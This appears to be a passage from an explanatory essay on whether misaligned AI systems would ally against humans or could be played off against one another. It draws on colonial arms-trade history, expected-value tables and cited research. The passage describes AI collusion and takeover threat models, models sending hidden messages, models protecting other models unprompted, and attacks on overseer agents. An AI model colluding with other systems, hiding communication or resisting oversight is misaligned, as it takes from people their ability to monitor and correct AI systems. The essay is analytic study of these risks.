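*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a December 2023 forum essay, uses a story to explain how rivals might come to terms. A member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to play off two industrial nations that hate each other, offering to guide one of them to resources and help it trap the other. The tribe loses because the two nations talk to each other far more often than to him. The side he approaches hints at his offer to gain an advantage in other negotiations, until its rival works out his plan and makes it a better offer.

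Rainilaiarivony had a similar experience in 1882. While the Malagasy envoys were still in Europe, a British politician publicly revealed how little Britain would do for Madagascar.

One reader objected that the story gets colonial history wrong. He argued that the colonisers mostly raced and fought one another, and that it mattered which side a tribe chose, since the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot. The essay's author replied by asking how often the colonised ended up better off by cleverly playing both sides. Ethiopia succeeded at this for forty years, but Samori's attempt to use Bouna against Britain and France failed within months.

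The essay also covers three older arguments, which concern ways of reaching agreement that colonial governments did not have.

1. Very capable systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the others by examining its own reasoning. They could then act together without exchanging a message.
2. They might inspect each other's code to check that a promise was honest.
3. They might build a joint successor and hand their resources over to it. If system A's aims give an outcome the value U_A and system B's give it U_B, the successor would maximise w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B, where w reflects A's bargaining strength. If A wanted red paperclips and B wanted blue ones, they could agree on 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue.

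Humans could not easily join such a bargain, because nobody knows how to write down human values in this form or check that a successor has them.

These arguments depend on many assumptions about how AI systems work. A neural network may have no separate, readable part that contains its aims, which would make the third method difficult and the second unreliable. A system that can copy itself to any computer might find it easy to break an agreement and escape punishment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining could fail even between superintelligent systems.

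A further objection is that people need not let AI systems run continuously. A system that answered one request at a time and kept no memory of it would have little opportunity to plot. However, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect competition to favour agents that act on their own and adapt while in use. If so, firms will be under pressure to give up this protection.

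### What an alliance would be worth

Much of the disagreement is about how far AI systems could trust one another and how useful human allies would be. Suppose two equally strong systems, A and B, are competing for 100 units of resources that people now hold. A war between them would destroy 20 units. With people's help, A would win 70 per cent of the time instead of 50, and in return people would keep 10 units.

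| A's choice | A's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Fight B alone | 0.5 × 80 = 40 |
| Fight B with people's help | 0.7 × 70 = 49 |
| Fight B with people as allies who add no strength | 0.5 × 70 = 35 |
| Split everything with B, which A fully trusts | 50 |
| Split everything with B, with a 20 per cent chance that B takes it all | 0.8 × 50 = 40 |

With these invented figures, A prefers to settle with B if it trusts B completely, but prefers to side with people if the chance of betrayal is above 2 per cent. If people's help has no value to A, it would settle with B even at a 20 per cent risk. Human allies would therefore be most useful early on, before AI systems became far more capable than people.

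People would also need A to keep its word after winning. Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish later broke their treaties with the native allies who had helped them take the Aztec capital.

### Several systems or one

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would probably be safer with several superintelligent systems than with one. In their example, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth will share human values, and people might gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that long wars between AI systems could kill people as bystanders, and they call their judgement tentative.

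The thought experiment depends on the systems being independent. If each of twenty independent systems has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If all twenty are copies of the same model, the chance stays at 10 per cent. One friendly system among nineteen hostile ones also might not protect anybody.

Whether several systems survive is a separate question. In the authors' simplest model, the first system attacks as soon as it can, and the second survives only if it has finished its defence by then. A single system wins whenever

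attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is the second system's delay in starting. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, a rival that starts 15 days late is ready after 25 days and survives. A rival that starts 60 days late does not. In one of their examples the lag is measured in months, while attacks and defences take days. They estimate at least a 92 per cent chance that a single system wins.

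The model assumes that bargaining cannot prevent the conflict, so it leaves out the outcome Kokotajlo fears, in which the strong systems make a deal with each other.

### Translating the arms trade

| Term | In the arms trade | With AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Governments, firms and merchants | A system that could defend people or report another system's plans |
| Buyer | A ruler, or men buying their own guns | Governments, companies or the public |
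| Payment | Ivory, gold, wages, neutrality | Computing power, property, legal rights |
| Transit | Ports such as Djibouti and Karachi | Data centres and networks |
| Agreement | Treaties that divided land or banned sales | A settlement among AI systems, perhaps a secret one |
| Upkeep | Cartridges, repairs, trained crews | People's ability to check, run and repair what they receive |

People start with an advantage over Menelik, who had to import his arms through ports that other powers controlled. They own the data centres that AI systems run on and could in principle cut a system off. As long as they can still tell what the systems are doing, their position is more like that of Britain, which controlled the port at Karachi, than that of the emir in Kabul, whose arms had to pass through it.

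Humans who relied on AI systems for defence would be in a worse position on upkeep than these rulers were. The Remingtons that Italy sold to Menelik still fired when he turned against Italy, but a cyber-defence that runs on its supplier's computers would stop working if the supplier withdrew it. Even if people ran the defence themselves, its maker might have hidden a fault in it that they could not find. They would also need the supplier's help to update it, much as rulers needed foreign cartridges.

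Humans are divided too, and an AI system could use their rivalries for its own ends by offering one government help against another. Italy similarly armed Menelik and later tried to use the lords of Tigray against him.

The suppliers' motives also differ. Selling rifles to Menelik carried no risk that Ethiopia would one day rule France. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, that misaligned systems would permanently lose their chance at most of the universe's resources if they helped people build a reliably aligned superintelligence. They would therefore have the strongest reason to collude just when people were about to succeed. The comparison with arms dealers would become weaker as people asked the systems for more help.

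### Shared training and copies

France and Italy had separate governments, armies and aims, but AI systems may be much more alike. Developers train them by similar methods on much of the same text, so two systems from rival companies could have similar aims, which would leave people with less rivalry to exploit.

Copies of one model are an extreme case. Hammond and colleagues note that because software is easy to duplicate, a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of copies. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of a few top models, the result would be "basically 10 minds". Copies would not necessarily cooperate, since each might want something for itself. But if they all wanted the same state of the world, none would have a reason to betray the others to people.

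Recent research on how AI systems treat each other gives mixed results. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that all the leading models tested, from several competing developers, tended to protect another model without being asked. This is some evidence against assuming that AI systems will be enemies by default, but protecting another system is far from joining it against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares write that models can already send each other hidden messages, even if their developers trained them separately.

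Hammond and colleagues include unprompted attacks on overseer agents among their case studies, so AI systems do sometimes act against each other. They divide the failures of groups of AI systems into three kinds: miscoordination between systems with the same goal, conflict between systems with different goals, and collusion where people want competition. People who tried to play AI systems off against each other would be trying to prevent collusion, but might cause conflict instead. Hammond and colleagues also warn that two systems that each faithfully serve their own user can come into conflict, because the users' interests may differ.

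### Speed

The colonial powers were slow to settle their quarrels. Britain and France argued over the arms trade at Muscat for more than ten years before they reached terms in 1914, and rifles kept reaching the frontier for much of that time. AI systems might settle a comparable dispute in minutes. If a government needed weeks to approve an offer, the rivalry could end before it replied.

There may be more warning than this suggests. AI systems could gradually get better at making agreements with one another, and people might notice smaller cases of collusion first and restrict the systems involved. With much more capable systems, though, people would struggle to judge which one was telling the truth about the others.

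### What people could pay with

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), published in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that current law traps humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. The paper proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can, which would provide a means of payment. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, and each side would lose future gains by attacking.

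Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, also expects AI agents to use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with people and each other.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib describes an outcome in which humans and misaligned AI systems ignore each other. People might let the systems leave and gather their own resources, and he suggests giving them Jupiter. A system that valued extra resources less as it gained more might accept such an offer. One that wanted as much as possible might refuse, because it would compare Jupiter with the whole solar system.

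Payment works only if the seller cannot more easily take it by force. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people living among rival AI systems to children who govern a city of feuding sociopaths and reward informers from a chest of treasure. This works until the sociopaths can seize the chest. The French merchants who sold to Menelik could not have taken his ivory by force, so they had to bring him rifles to get it. France could take the Buré goldfield from Samori, and after it did, he could no longer buy guns with its gold.

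Legal rights might hold their value better than treasure, because an AI system that destroyed the courts would also destroy its own legal claims. But a system would first have to believe that people would honour its claims once they no longer needed its help.
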